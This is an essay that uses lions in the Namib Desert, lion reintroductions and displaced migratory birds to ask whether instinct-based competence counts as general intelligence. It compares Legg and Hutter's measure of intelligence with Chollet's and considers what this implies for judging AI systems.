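# Instinct, Learning and General Intelligence: What Animal Competence Shows About What AI Could Acquire

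## What do instinct, learning and general intelligence mean?

Animals do many difficult things that nobody teaches them. Biologists and psychologists explain part of this competence by instinct, which an animal inherits as a member of its species, and part by learning, which each animal does for itself. They have argued since Darwin's day about how to separate the two. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem. They want to know whether a competent system is good only at what its makers prepared it for or has general intelligence, the ability to become good at many kinds of things.

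Lions make a convenient test case for both discussions. A lion hunts, raises young and holds territory without any schooling. Someone can grant all of this and still deny that the lion is generally intelligent, by the following argument:

1. Lions achieve long-term ends, such as bringing cubs to adulthood and keeping a territory for years.
2. They achieve these ends by instinct.
3. Instinct works only in the environment in which it evolved. For lions that is the savanna, and in the Sahara the same instincts would be useless.
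4. So the competence of lions is not general intelligence.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that general intelligence would still be useful in the Sahara. The remark about long-term ends is a concession that doesn't support the conclusion, but it explains why the argument matters outside zoology. If lions achieve long-term ends without general intelligence, then a machine's success at long-term ends doesn't prove that it has general intelligence either. The argument depends mainly on two claims, that lions live by instinct and that instinct fails away from home. "Instinct" has to mean the same thing in both, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

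### The rival view

The opposing position holds that a lion already has a general ability, because no two hunts on the savanna are the same. The wind shifts, the ground is soft after rain, the zebra breaks left instead of right, and in a dry year the herds are somewhere else. Most of the situations a lion meets are new in their details, both to the lion and to its ancestors, so a fixed list of movements, one per situation, could not cover them. The lion must therefore have something that lets it act suitably in circumstances for which nothing prepared it exactly, and it must act at once, on partial information, with a heavy body. On this view, moving a lion to the Sahara shows only that every ability has limits.

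Chollet (2019) does not hold this view, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* offers some support for it. He points out that human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet can climb Everest and swim across lakes. He thinks this is because evolution has to favour adaptability, in movement as much as in thought. He also observes that people seldom call octopus camouflage intelligent, even though it is complex and adaptable, because it does not resemble anything humans do. But he does not equate bodily skill with intelligence, and he regards inborn reflexes as too specific to interest anyone building a human-like AI, unless they also want to build a human body.

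Much of the disagreement is about how to count environments. A lion has mastered a single thing if the whole savanna is one environment, but it generalises constantly if every hunt is a slightly different one. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong.

### The terms

*Instinct*, or innate behaviour, is behaviour that develops reliably in a species without the animal learning it from examples or reward. *Learning* is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour or knowledge caused by its own experience, including what it observes in others. *Sensorimotor skill* is the ability to perceive the surroundings and control a body in real time, as in walking, stalking or grasping. A lion's stalk is a sensorimotor skill whether it comes from instinct, learning or, most likely, a mixture of the two.

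"Long-term ends" is also ambiguous. A *represented goal* is an outcome that the individual anticipates and that guides its choice of action. An *as-if goal* is an outcome that behaviour reliably produces because selection favoured it, without the individual anticipating it. A lioness creeping through grass may well anticipate catching a zebra. It is much harder to believe that she anticipates grandchildren, though her behaviour tends to produce them.

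The *ancestral environment* is the set of conditions in which selection shaped a species' inherited behaviour. An *evolved specialisation* is competence that selection shaped for particular recurring problems. *Transfer* is the use of competence from one environment or task in a different one. It can be harmful, as in an *evolutionary trap*, where the environment has changed so that a cue that once led to good choices now leads to harmful ones. Engineers worry about a similar problem, *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it.

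*General intelligence* is the ability to become competent in many kinds of task and environment, including kinds for which the learner has no built-in skill. An example from writing on AI compares humans with bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can look at both structures and think of an enormous dam with a honeycomb of supports inside it. The example shows the range of things humans can learn. It doesn't assume any theory of how they learn, or that human intelligence is fully general, which is disputed. It is also compatible with weaker forms of general intelligence, so a lion could have a little of the same ability while falling far short of a human engineer.

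### Four meanings of "innate"

People who call a behaviour innate may mean that it is present at birth, that the animal did not learn it, that it always takes the same rigid form, or that the whole species shares it. The confusion goes back at least to 1895, when the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan listed the definitions then in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reprints his list. Some of his contemporaries held that instincts were unconscious, while others held that consciousness was what distinguished them. Darwin thought humans had fewer instincts than other animals, while William James thought they had more.

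A trait can be instinctive in one sense and not in another. *Ethology, the Comparative Study of Animal Behavior* (Eibl-Eibesfeldt and Kramer, 1958) recounts how Douglas Spalding, a nineteenth-century naturalist, kept nestling swallows in cages too narrow for them to practise any flying movement. When he released them at the age when swallows normally fly, they flew excellently at the first attempt. Flight in swallows is therefore unlearned, though no swallow can fly at birth. An unlearned trait need not be inherited either. The entry *Innateness* gives the example of cuts and scratches, which nobody learns and nobody is born with. A trait can also belong to nearly the whole species because each member learned it separately, as almost every human adult has learned that fire burns.

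Instinctive behaviour is not always rigid. When a female common shelduck threatens neighbouring ducks from beside her mate, the angle of her neck depends on where the neighbours stand. In a related mallard display, a sufficiently excited female turns her head back over her shoulder even if that points it away from the neighbour. Livnat (2016), in *Simplification, innateness, and the absorption of meaning from context*, takes both examples from the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz. The mallard's display is what most people picture when they hear that instinct is useless in the wrong place, but the shelduck's shows that a threat posture can be part of a species' natural repertoire and still adjust to the situation.

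The claim that lions live by instinct is plausible, if at all, when "instinct" means unlearned, but the claim that instinct fails in the Sahara is plausible when it means rigid. The argument therefore works only if unlearned behaviour is also rigid. The early Lorenz held something close to that view. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he thought that experience does not modify instinctive patterns or make them more flexible.

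Other theorists understood instinct differently. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, reserved "instinct" for definite, untaught knowledge of how to perform a complex act. He allowed that animals also inherit general capacities, such as the ability to imitate, but he refused to call those instincts. In his usage, a lion could inherit a great deal and still have few instincts. James thought that most instincts exist to start habits, then fade as learning and reason take over.

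The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman made the most influential attack on Lorenz in 1953. According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, he accepted the observation that inexperienced animals can show stereotyped behaviour typical of their species. But he rejected a sharp division between behaviour that comes from the genes and behaviour that comes from experience. He argued that every behaviour develops in stages. At each stage the animal, already a product of its genes and earlier surroundings, interacts with its present surroundings to produce the next stage. He objected even to saying that heredity interacts with environment. The interaction, he wrote in a passage quoted in Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, "is between organism and environment!"

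One of Lehrman's examples was pecking in newly hatched chicks, which Lorenz considered innate. Lehrman drew on embryo studies by the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo. The online post *Updating down to 3%, in part due to 1950′s arguments on ethology* summarises these studies as tracing the peck back to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that calling pecking innate does nothing to explain how it develops. He also complained that once scientists find that a behaviour has one property from the "instinct" family, they assume it has the others. This complaint applies almost word for word to the lion argument.

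Dhein thinks both complaints are more limited than their supporters suppose. A biologist can study how an adult toad's nervous system shoots out its tongue without first settling how that nervous system developed, and "instinct" is still a useful word for this purpose. Dhein suggests treating the faulty inferences as hypotheses. That seems right, and it makes the lion argument more modest. If a lion's stalking turns out to be unlearned, the claim that it is also rigid, and so useless in a desert, is a guess that we could test, rather than something that follows from the meaning of "instinct".

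### Two measures of intelligence

Definitions in words leave unclear how much credit an animal should get for skills it never had to acquire. Two mathematical definitions give opposite answers.

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. The total reward can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

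Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

The formula has no term for where an agent's skill came from. A lion born with perfect hunting technique gets the same credit for a kill as a lion that practised for years. The measure's breadth keeps it from rewarding pure specialists. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful anywhere else, its score is very low, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

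The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this reason for favouring the simple ones. A lion's savanna would take an extremely long program to describe, so its weight is minute. A game that rewards the player for switching from one lever to the other takes a very short program, so it would count for more than everything a lion does on the savanna.

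Chollet's definition concerns how a system came by its skill. He notes that a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, and that neither purchase shows any power to handle something new. So he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For a single task, with the skill reached held constant, the measure simplifies to

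generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

A *prior* is knowledge or bias that a learner has before its own experience begins, measured here as the share of a good solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, the share of the solution that one would still have to work out given both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the behaviour that worked best in training remains good enough afterwards.

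An example with invented numbers shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose there are two cats and only two environments. The savanna has a 2-bit description, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and the desert has a 3-bit description, which gives it a weight of 1/8. One cat, the Born Hunter, is born with most of its savanna technique. The other, the Learner, is born with very little and goes hungry while it learns, but eventually hunts equally well on the savanna.

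| | Born Hunter | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime reward, savanna | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lifetime reward, desert | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Legg and Hutter's sum** | **0.25** | **0.19** |
| Priors, savanna hunting | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience, savanna hunting | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Generalisation difficulty, savanna hunting | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Chollet's ratio, savanna hunting** | **0.11** | **0.50** |

Legg and Hutter's measure puts the Born Hunter ahead because it scores performance regardless of how the skill was acquired, while Chollet's puts the Learner far ahead. Inborn technique lowers the Born Hunter's score under Chollet's ratio because it adds to the priors in the denominator and leaves less to work out in the numerator. The disagreement between the measures depends on how much of the world is savanna. With two more environments that have the desert's weight and rewards, the Born Hunter loses its lead under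 Legg and Hutter's measure, much as the specialist Deep Blue does. Its sum rises to 0.30, and the Learner's rises to about 0.31.

So a defender of the lion argument should prefer Chollet's measure, and can say that the lion's skill in its own habitat is mostly evidence about evolution. But the measure does not show that lions lack intelligence, because that depends on what a lion can learn beyond what it started with. Priors are not a defect in Chollet's account, since a learner with no assumptions could not learn from data, and he considers inborn assumptions the source of the human ability to generalise.

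Neither number can be calculated for a real lion, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Chollet's practical substitute is a set of abstract puzzles called ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet says his definition is not the one true definition. He ties it to tasks that matter to humans and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of ranking every possible mind on one absolute scale.

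### Why a displaced animal may fail

Lions already live in parts of the Namib Desert, but suppose that someone releases a savanna lion in the middle of the Sahara and it dies. It could have died for any of these reasons:

1. Its body does not suit the place. It overheats, or its build is wrong for chasing prey over sand.
2. The place holds too little food or water for any large cat, however clever.
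3. It lacks knowledge that it could have gained, such as where the water is or how the local prey escapes.
4. It cannot learn what the new place demands, however long it lives there.

Only the inability to learn bears directly on general intelligence. A physicist without water would also die in the Sahara within days, but that wouldn't show that physicists cannot learn. Legg and Hutter illustrate the general point with a game. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player gets the note for every "yes". A sensible player soon says "yes" every time, not knowing that the thirteenth "yes" will get them shot. A player who never saw the pattern might say "no" at that moment and live, but this wouldn't make them more intelligent.

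Missing knowledge is the hardest of these to tell apart from an inability to learn, because the two look identical on the first day. Ethologists met the same difficulty in experiments that deprive a young animal of some experience. Lorenz considered a stickleback that had never seen a rival's red belly. If the fish attacks a red-bellied dummy at first sight, he argued, it must have inherited the information. If it does not attack, the experimenter learns much less. *How not to identify innate behaviors* explains that the deprivation may have damaged something the response needs to develop. Legg and Hutter mention another risk, which is that humans design animal tests around human senses, bodies and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses. A fair version of the Sahara test would have to give the lion water and enough food to survive,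 leave it there for months, and record whether its hunting improved.

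## What do lions do in a desert or in country new to them?

Nobody has moved a savanna lion to the Sahara and kept it alive to see what it would learn, but two kinds of evidence come fairly close. Since 1997, a research project has tracked a small population of lions in the Namib Desert, on the Atlantic side of southern Africa. Conservationists have also moved hundreds of lions to places new to them, including a few lions that had grown up in captivity without hunting.

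### The lions of the Skeleton Coast

*Lions (Panthera leo) specialising on a marine diet in the Skeleton Coast* (Stander, 2019) describes a part of the northern Namib that gets between 0 and 100 mm of rain a year. Prey is scarce and follows the unpredictable rain, so the lions range over enormous areas. The home ranges of five prides averaged 4,726 km², nearly twice the area of Luxembourg and the largest on record for the species. Elephants, giraffes, antelope and lions find food, water and shelter in the area's riverbeds, which carry water only occasionally.

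In the 1980s some of these lions fed on the beach. One short study recorded 14 cases of lions eating Cape fur seals, and in 1985 an observer saw a male eating a stranded pilot whale. But the lions also raided livestock, and farmers shot or poisoned them. By 1990 all known lions in Skeleton Coast National Park were dead, and the park had no resident lions until 2001. About 20 lions survived in mountains on the desert's eastern edge. As the population recovered, prides spread back towards the coast, and in early 2002 three lionesses reached the sea.

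For about 15 years the returning lions made little use of what they found there. Four seal colonies lay within their reach, but none of the lions Stander tracked visited one. In roughly a decade from 2006, observers saw lions feeding on adult seals nine times and could confirm only three of those seals as lion kills. One pride visited the mouth of the Hoanib River eight times between August 2014 and November 2015, for about a week each time. It went there mainly for gemsbok, a large antelope, which came to the springs and green grass.

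This changed in 2017, after poor rains. In April a lioness in bad condition caught ten cormorants and a brown hyena in two days at Torra Bay. She then moved down the coast and killed at least eight adult seals in four weeks.

Stander followed three younger lionesses, from the Hoanib pride, for much longer. Their mother had died when they were barely a year old. In March 2017, driven by hunger, they crossed the dunes and swam to an island at a freshwater spring, where they began killing the cormorants that roosted there at night. They became skilled at catching other waterbirds too, including flamingos. Then they followed the cormorant flocks out to the mudflats and beaches, where seals were resting. At first they ate only dead seals, five that they found and two that they took from brown hyenas. Early in 2018, about a year after their first cormorants, they started killing seals. They began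 with animals less than a year old and later took seals of more than 50 kg, including a few adult females.

Between May 2017 and November 2018 Stander watched the three lionesses on 62 days and reconstructed other hunts from their tracks. This is what they killed and ate:

| Prey | Number | Edible meat (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Seals under a year old | 13 | 273 |
| Larger seals | 5 | 240 |
| Cormorants | 60 | 87 |
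| Flamingos | 2 | 4 |
| **All marine prey** | **80** | **604** |
| Gemsbok, porcupines, jackals and teals | 9 | 97 |
| **Total** | **89** | **701** |

Stander reports that marine animals made up 79% of the animals the lionesses ate and 86% of the meat. His counts support the figure for meat, but 80 of the 89 animals were marine, which is 90%. His text gives both 13 and 18 seals because the 13 includes only the youngest. Most of the kills were birds, but seals provided nearly three quarters of the meat, so learning to kill seals mattered far more to the lionesses' diet than you would guess from the number of kills.

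Stander thinks that knowledge of the seals died with the lions of the 1980s, and that the population regained it only in 2017. He may be right, but hunger could explain the timing just as well. A few lions had eaten seals since 2006, and perhaps the rest had no reason to while there were gemsbok to eat. Smithsonian Magazine's *In Namibia, Lions Are King of the Beach* dates the three lionesses' switch to coastal prey to 2015 rather than 2017, and also links the change to drought, which had devastated the park's antelope and zebra.

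The three lionesses moved from roosting birds to carcasses to young seals to adult seals. Hunger doesn't explain that order, which looks like the result of learning. But the lionesses were also growing, and added strength could explain some of their progress from small seals to large ones. The lioness at Torra Bay seems to have gone from cormorants to adult seals within weeks. A comparison with orphans of the same age that grew up inland would help separate practice from growth, but no such comparison exists.

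Even so, the episode is a problem for the argument that lions live by instinct and that instinct works only on the savanna. The lionesses succeeded either by instinct, in which case a lion's instincts work on a beach, or by learning, in which case lions do not live by instinct alone. A defender could reply that the instinct is very broad, something like "stalk whatever looks catchable", and that experience supplies the details. I think that is a reasonable description of lions, but an instinct that broad is not limited to the savanna.

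The defender's better reply is that these were never savanna lions. Lions have lived in the Namib for centuries, and Stander describes them as uniquely adapted to it. The three lionesses' pride already knew the river mouth. Their case shows that desert lions can take up new prey, but it does not show whether a Serengeti lion could. The evidence also comes from four animals, and nobody knows how many other hungry lions tried the coast and failed. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the wider population fell from 150 to 80 during nearly eight years of drought.

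### Lions released in new places

Lions face unfamiliar ground when conservationists move them to another reserve. *Assessing the Social Cohesion of a Translocated Pride of White Lions* reports that about 800 lions were moved between small fenced reserves in South Africa from 1990 to 2013.

Hunter, Pretorius and colleagues (2007), in *Restoring lions Panthera leo to northern KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa*, followed 15 wild-caught lions and their reintroduction over 13 years. They released the lions at Phinda, a private reserve in a region where resident lions were last recorded in 1938. They kept the lions in a pen for six to eight weeks before each release and gave them no food afterwards. Most of the lions in the first two releases were only 12 to 18 months old. None of the 15 starved. Poachers' snares killed five, and staff destroyed three others that had killed a tourist 55 days after their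 release. The other twelve, including the five that later died in snares, all lived for at least 398 days after release.

So a lion's competence does not depend on knowing a particular piece of ground. But Phinda is woodland and grassland stocked with antelope and zebra, not a desert. An electrified fence also kept the lions in, and Hunter and colleagues believe they would otherwise have wandered off. The fence may have made the lions look more adaptable than they were, since they could not leave for somewhere they preferred.

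Captive-born animals provide a more direct test of instinct, because they inherit much the same instincts as wild-born members of their species but have little or no experience of feeding themselves. If hunting were entirely instinctive, the two groups should do about equally well after release. *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* (Jule, Leaver and Lea, 2008) reviewed the release of 983 captive-born and 1,169 wild-born carnivores in Africa, Europe and North America. Over monitoring periods of 6 to 18 months, 32% of the captive-born animals survived, compared with 53% of the wild-born.

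Those 21 percentage points are not a good measure of the value of learning to hunt, because people caused more than half of the deaths, for instance by shooting animals or hitting them with vehicles (Owen 2008, *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released*). People also killed captive-born animals more often than wild-caught ones, according to Discover's *Recall of the Wild*. An animal shot by a farmer may have been an excellent hunter, but its death lowers the survival rate as much as a death from starvation.

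An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 68 of 100 captive-born animals die, 40 of them killed by people, and that 47 of 100 wild-born animals die, 25 of them killed by people. The gap in total deaths is 21, but the gap in deaths from other causes is only 6 (28 versus 22). Even that smaller gap would be hard to interpret, because some of the animals that people killed might have starved later. Captive-born animals probably do hunt less well, since Owen also reports that they were more likely to starve, but we can't tell how much less well from the overall survival rates.

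Jule attributes the extra deaths partly to captive-born animals' lack of fear of people and of new things. An animal that has learned in a zoo that people bring food may walk up to a farmer expecting to be fed. This failure to cope with a new environment comes from learning rather than instinct, which shows that learned behaviour, like instinct, can be tied to the place where it originated.

Later releases went better. *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) covers 297 animals released between 2007 and 2021. It counts a release as a success if the animal survived in the wild for six months, and counts recapture as failure. By that measure, 64% of captive-born animals succeeded, against 70% of wild-born ones. The two reviews cover different species and periods, so the comparison is loose.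 Still, the six-point gap between captive-born and wild-born animals would be surprisingly small if captive-born carnivores could not acquire the skills of wild ones.

Preparation also seems to help. In the same data, 82% of animals succeeded when handlers let them get used to the release site first, compared with 60% of those released immediately. Animals aged two or younger did better than older ones, 87% against 71%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that younger animals adjust their behaviour more easily, though they may also be less inclined to head for home.

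*Reintroducing top predators to the wild is risky but necessary* (Thomas, 2023) lists lions among the species least able to survive release. This may reflect conditions in the reserves as much as the lions' own abilities. Lions and cheetahs made up 92% of releases into fenced reserves, which often hold many competing predators. Across all species, 56% of fenced releases succeeded, compared with 71% of unfenced ones.

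### Can captive-born lions hunt?

A study of captive-born lions in South Africa comes closest to a fair version of the Sahara test. *Ecology of the white lion* (Turner, 2023) describes two groups of white lions, which have a rare pale coat but belong to the same species as other lions. The founding group consisted of a hand-reared six-year-old lioness and her three offspring, which had left Johannesburg Zoo at three months old. Turner's team released them into a fenced area of natural bush and supplied carcasses as needed. After two months the lions no longer needed them. Over the next eight months, the white lions' kill rates did not differ significantly from those of two wild lionesses that later lived in the same area.

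The founding group had only 3 km² to search, and the managers restocked the prey every year. They also kept out rival lions and the most dangerous prey, such as buffalo and giraffe. Because of these easy conditions, the study is weak evidence that zoo lions could survive in open country, but it is reasonable evidence that adult lions can still become competent hunters after growing up without the need to hunt.

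Booyens (2021), in *The introduction of captive bred African lions (Panthera leo)*, reports a similar result from a much larger reserve. In 2017 its managers released a ten-year-old male and four two-year-old females, all from captive facilities and none trained to hunt. The managers had first kept the lions in an enclosure for six weeks and fed them wildebeest and zebra carcasses. Once released, the lions fed themselves, and some of their young later did the same after leaving the pride. Dense vegetation hid most of the hunts, so Booyens judged the lions' success from their body condition and from changes in prey numbers.

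*Does captivity influence territorial and hunting behaviour?* (Dunston, Abell and colleagues, 2017) compared two captive-origin prides with a wild one. All three prides established territories, and the researchers found no evidence that origin affected how the lions hunted or used their land. But a comparison of only three prides could easily miss a real difference.

Many lion biologists remain opposed to releasing captive lions. Hunter, White and colleagues (2013), in *Walking with lions*, point out that wild founders had re-established lions in at least 37 reserves by 2007, while the commercial breeding programmes they criticise had restored no lions to the wild since 1999. They also report that in captive prides intended for release, males killed adult females for no apparent reason, and one female stole and killed other lionesses' cubs. These are good reasons to prefer wild lions for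 conservation, but they have more to do with social life, disease and ancestry than with whether a captive lion can learn to catch a wildebeest.

### How cubs become hunters

Wild cubs depend on adults until they are at least 18 months old, which the Phinda study gives as the minimum age at which young lions can forage independently. This long dependence doesn't by itself show how much of hunting is learned, because cubs are also growing during those months, and a half-sized lion would struggle to pull down a zebra even with perfect technique.

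The captive-born lions amount to an accidental version of the deprivation experiments that Lorenz defended. Turner's young white lions grew up with a hand-reared mother, and Booyens's young lionesses came straight from a captive facility. Neither group is likely to have had an experienced hunter to copy, yet both came to feed themselves. So lions can apparently develop basic hunting skill without a skilled adult's example.

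It is unclear whether captive lions can develop the ability to hunt without practice. Turner's lions relied on extra food for two months, which suggests that they still had something to learn. Even before their release, captive lions may practise parts of the hunt on one another in play. No one recorded in detail how the released lions' technique changed. Turner's team located the lions three times a day and counted kills. Booyens concludes that the released lions taught their young to hunt, but the young animals' ability to feed themselves doesn't establish this, because they could have learned by watching, by trying for themselves, or by both.

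My best guess is that stalking, chasing and seizing develop in any reasonably healthy lion that gets the chance to use them, and that lions learn mostly from experience which animals are worth chasing and where to find them. The Skeleton Coast lionesses fit this well. They lost their mother about six months before the usual minimum age of independence, and after that they mainly had to discover new prey. This remains a guess because nobody has raised cubs under controlled conditions to test it, and the closest displacement experiments, in which researchers moved migrating birds, concern a very different skill.

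### How close did lions come to the Sahara?

Lions lived in North Africa, on the northern side of the Sahara, until the 1940s, according to Hunter, White and colleagues. They probably also lived in the middle of the Sahara from about 11,000 to 5,000 years ago, when large parts of it had lakes, rivers and grassland. Cooper, Dugmore and colleagues (2021), in *A kingdom in decline*, point to rock art from that period showing lions and other large animals. The sites they map include Tassili n'Ajjer in Algeria and Aïr in Niger, both now surrounded by desert.

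Rock art is weaker evidence than bones, since an artist may have seen a lion somewhere else. Cooper and colleagues also estimated the lions' past range by combining 1,135 records of where lions have lived with reconstructions of past climates. Those reconstructions fail to reproduce the green Sahara, so the researchers regard their estimate of the lions' Saharan range 6,000 years ago as a minimum. They conclude that the drying of the Sahara, which they date to around that time, dramatically reduced lions' range across North Africa.

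Lions are expected in semi-desert but not in true desert. Even the Namib lions, whose habitat Stander calls hyper-arid, depend on riverbeds, springs and now the sea. How a lion would fare in the Sahara therefore depends on when and where it was released. One released 8,000 years ago might have found antelope by a lake, but one released in the dry interior today would be in serious trouble.

Lack of food and water, one of the four possible reasons for the lion's failure, would probably be enough on its own. A Namib pride already needs thousands of square kilometres. If prey in the Saharan interior were ten times scarcer, a pride would need about 47,000 km² on a crude proportional estimate, an area larger than Denmark. Cooper and colleagues think that lions tolerate climatic extremes poorly, so the lion's body might fail as well. However, their climate maps cannot separate the direct effect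 of heat on lions from its effect on prey, so it is unclear how much the body itself matters.

Not knowing the area would make things worse for a newcomer. Adult lions in the Namib return to particular food patches at intervals, which Stander takes as a sign that they keep a mental map. A newcomer would have no such map and would not know to head for an oasis 50 km away. The lionesses on the Skeleton Coast had about a year to progress to killing seals, with plenty of cormorants to eat in the meantime, but a lion without water would have only days to find some.

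The remaining possible reason, an inability to learn, is the one that matters for general intelligence. These observations give it little support, but they don't rule it out, because none of the lions had to learn anything very different from ordinary hunting. Seals rest on open beaches and cormorants roost in crowds, so a lion that can already stalk and grab prey has a good start with both. A harder test would be a place where food was plentiful but stalking was useless, and nobody has watched lions try to live in one.

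## When do instincts fail outside the environment that shaped them?

Inherited behaviour that works in an animal's ancestral environment can fail when people change something it relies on. Young starlings have flown to the wrong country, beetles have courted beer bottles, and newly hatched turtles crawl towards streetlights and die. Lions that learned to hunt seals fit much less well with the claim that instinct is useless outside its ancestral environment.

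An instinct has a cue, a response, and a link between the two. A sea turtle that hatches at night crawls towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a natural beach is normally the sea. The brightness is the cue, the crawl is the response, and the link is whatever in the turtle's nervous system makes it crawl towards brightness rather than away from it. When an instinct fails in a new environment, it helps to identify which of the three is at fault, because experience can correct some faults far more easily than others.

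### Starlings flown to Switzerland

Every autumn, common starlings pass through the Netherlands on their way to winter quarters that include northern France and southern England. Between 1948 and 1957 the Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck and his helpers caught 11,247 of them in the dunes near The Hague. They put a numbered ring on each bird, flew it to Basel, Zürich or Geneva, and released it, usually within a day. Of these birds, 7,460 were in their first autumn and had never seen their winter quarters. The other 3,787 were adults that had made the journey before. As a control, the team also ringed about 7,500 first-year birds and released them in the Netherlands.

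Flying the starlings to Switzerland tested whether they knew their destination or only a direction and a rough distance. A starling that leaves the Netherlands heading southwest and ends up in northern France could be using either kind of knowledge. Switzerland is about 600 km south-southeast of the dunes. From there, a starling that knew only the direction and distance would fly to southern France or Spain, while one that knew its destination would have to turn northwest.

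Displaced first-year starlings kept to their original migratory direction, while adults found their usual destination. According to Newman and Warter's (1960) summary in *Recent Literature*, Perdeck (1958) based this result in *Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Starlings* on 354 recoveries of displaced birds. That is about 3% of the birds he moved. He later flew another 3,588 starlings to Barcelona, with broadly similar results.

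Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, went back to the paper records and analysed them with modern statistics. They counted only birds that someone found during the same autumn or winter, more than 50 km from where Perdeck had released them. The average directions for the Swiss experiment were as follows, where 225° is southwest and 270° is west:

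| Group | Mean direction | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| First-year, released in the Netherlands | 220° | 100 |
| First-year, moved to Switzerland | 237° | 64 |
| Adults moved to Switzerland, found in October or November | 211° | 12 |
| Adults moved to Switzerland, found in December or January | 293° | 12 |
| Local Swiss birds, ringed in autumn | 215° | 34 |
| Local Swiss birds, ringed in the breeding season | 213° | 16 |

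The adults apparently also set out in the usual direction and took some weeks to correct their course. Those found in autumn had gone southwest, much like the young birds, and only those found in winter had gone northwest. But the sample is only twelve birds, and those found in autumn were not the same birds as those found in winter.

In spring the young birds returned to their normal breeding range, which they knew. Newman and Warter report that the following autumn they tended to go back to the "wrong" winter quarters where they had ended up the year before. A single winter there had been enough for them to learn it as a destination.

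The young starlings may also not have made much of a mistake. They missed their population's winter quarters, but starlings can live well in southern France and Spain, and Perdeck did not set out to measure whether the displaced birds survived worse. His experiment is good evidence that an unlearned direction doesn't adjust to a new starting point, but it isn't evidence that the direction was useless there, which is what the lion argument claims about the Sahara.

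### Did the young birds inherit the direction?

Perdeck recognized that the displaced young starlings might simply have joined Swiss starlings, since the species is highly social and he had no reliable data on where the Swiss birds went in autumn. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture*, a review of how animals navigate in groups, interprets the result this way, as evidence that young birds follow others of their species.

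Pot and colleagues tested this idea with ringing records that Perdeck did not have. Swiss starlings headed about 22 degrees further south than the displaced young birds, and they regularly crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, which none of the recovered young birds had done. The young birds did not follow displaced adults either, since those released with adults took much the same direction as those released only with other young birds. The comparison with local Spanish starlings supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because it rests on only 39 recoveries of displaced and local birds combined. *Data from: Correction* (2025), a dataset accompanying a later correction to the paper, repeats the original conclusion in its summary.

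That evidence addresses copying after release, but the young starlings were already migrating when Perdeck's team caught them. They could have learned the direction from older birds before they reached the dunes, and Pot and colleagues accept that learning may have played some part. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that first-year birds don't know their destination, but weaker evidence that their direction is instinctive, meaning unlearned.

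Helbig (1991) studied blackcaps, small warblers that migrate southwest from western Germany but southeast from eastern Austria. Researchers crossed the two populations and tested the hand-raised young in cages that show which way a bird tries to leave. The young chose directions between those of their parents, though they had no experienced bird to copy. In another experiment, researchers raised pied flycatchers indoors from three days old, with no view of the sun or stars. In autumn 35 of these birds headed south on average, with a lot of scatter, and in spring a smaller group headed northeast, both of which are suitable directions for the season.

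*Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) describes these experiments and adds that hybrids don't always take an intermediate direction. In central Sweden, willow warblers that migrate southwest interbreed with others that migrate southeast. Their offspring go one way or the other, depending mainly on two regions of the genome.

### Other displaced migrants

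When starlings are displaced during migration, inexperienced birds follow an inherited direction, while experienced ones head for a known place. Only some of the other displacements fit this pattern. A dash means the work discussed here gives no result for that age group.

| Species | Distance moved | Did first-year birds correct? | Did experienced birds correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starling | about 600 km | No | Yes |
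| Hooded crow | 750 km | No | No |
| White-crowned sparrow | 3,700 km | No, but disputed | Yes |
| White-throated sparrow | across North America | – | Not soon after release |
| Common cuckoo | 1,800 km | Yes | – |
| Whitethroat, garden warbler and willow warbler | 1,100 km | Yes | – |

The sparrow results rest on small samples. A team led by Kasper Thorup flew white-crowned sparrows from Washington State to New Jersey and tracked them by radio from small aircraft. Eight adults headed west-southwest on average, towards their usual wintering area, while nine young birds flew almost due south. But Rabøl (2023), in *Juvenile White-crowned Sparrows compensate for displacement from western to eastern US*, reanalysed the headings and concluded that the young birds had also compensated for the displacement.

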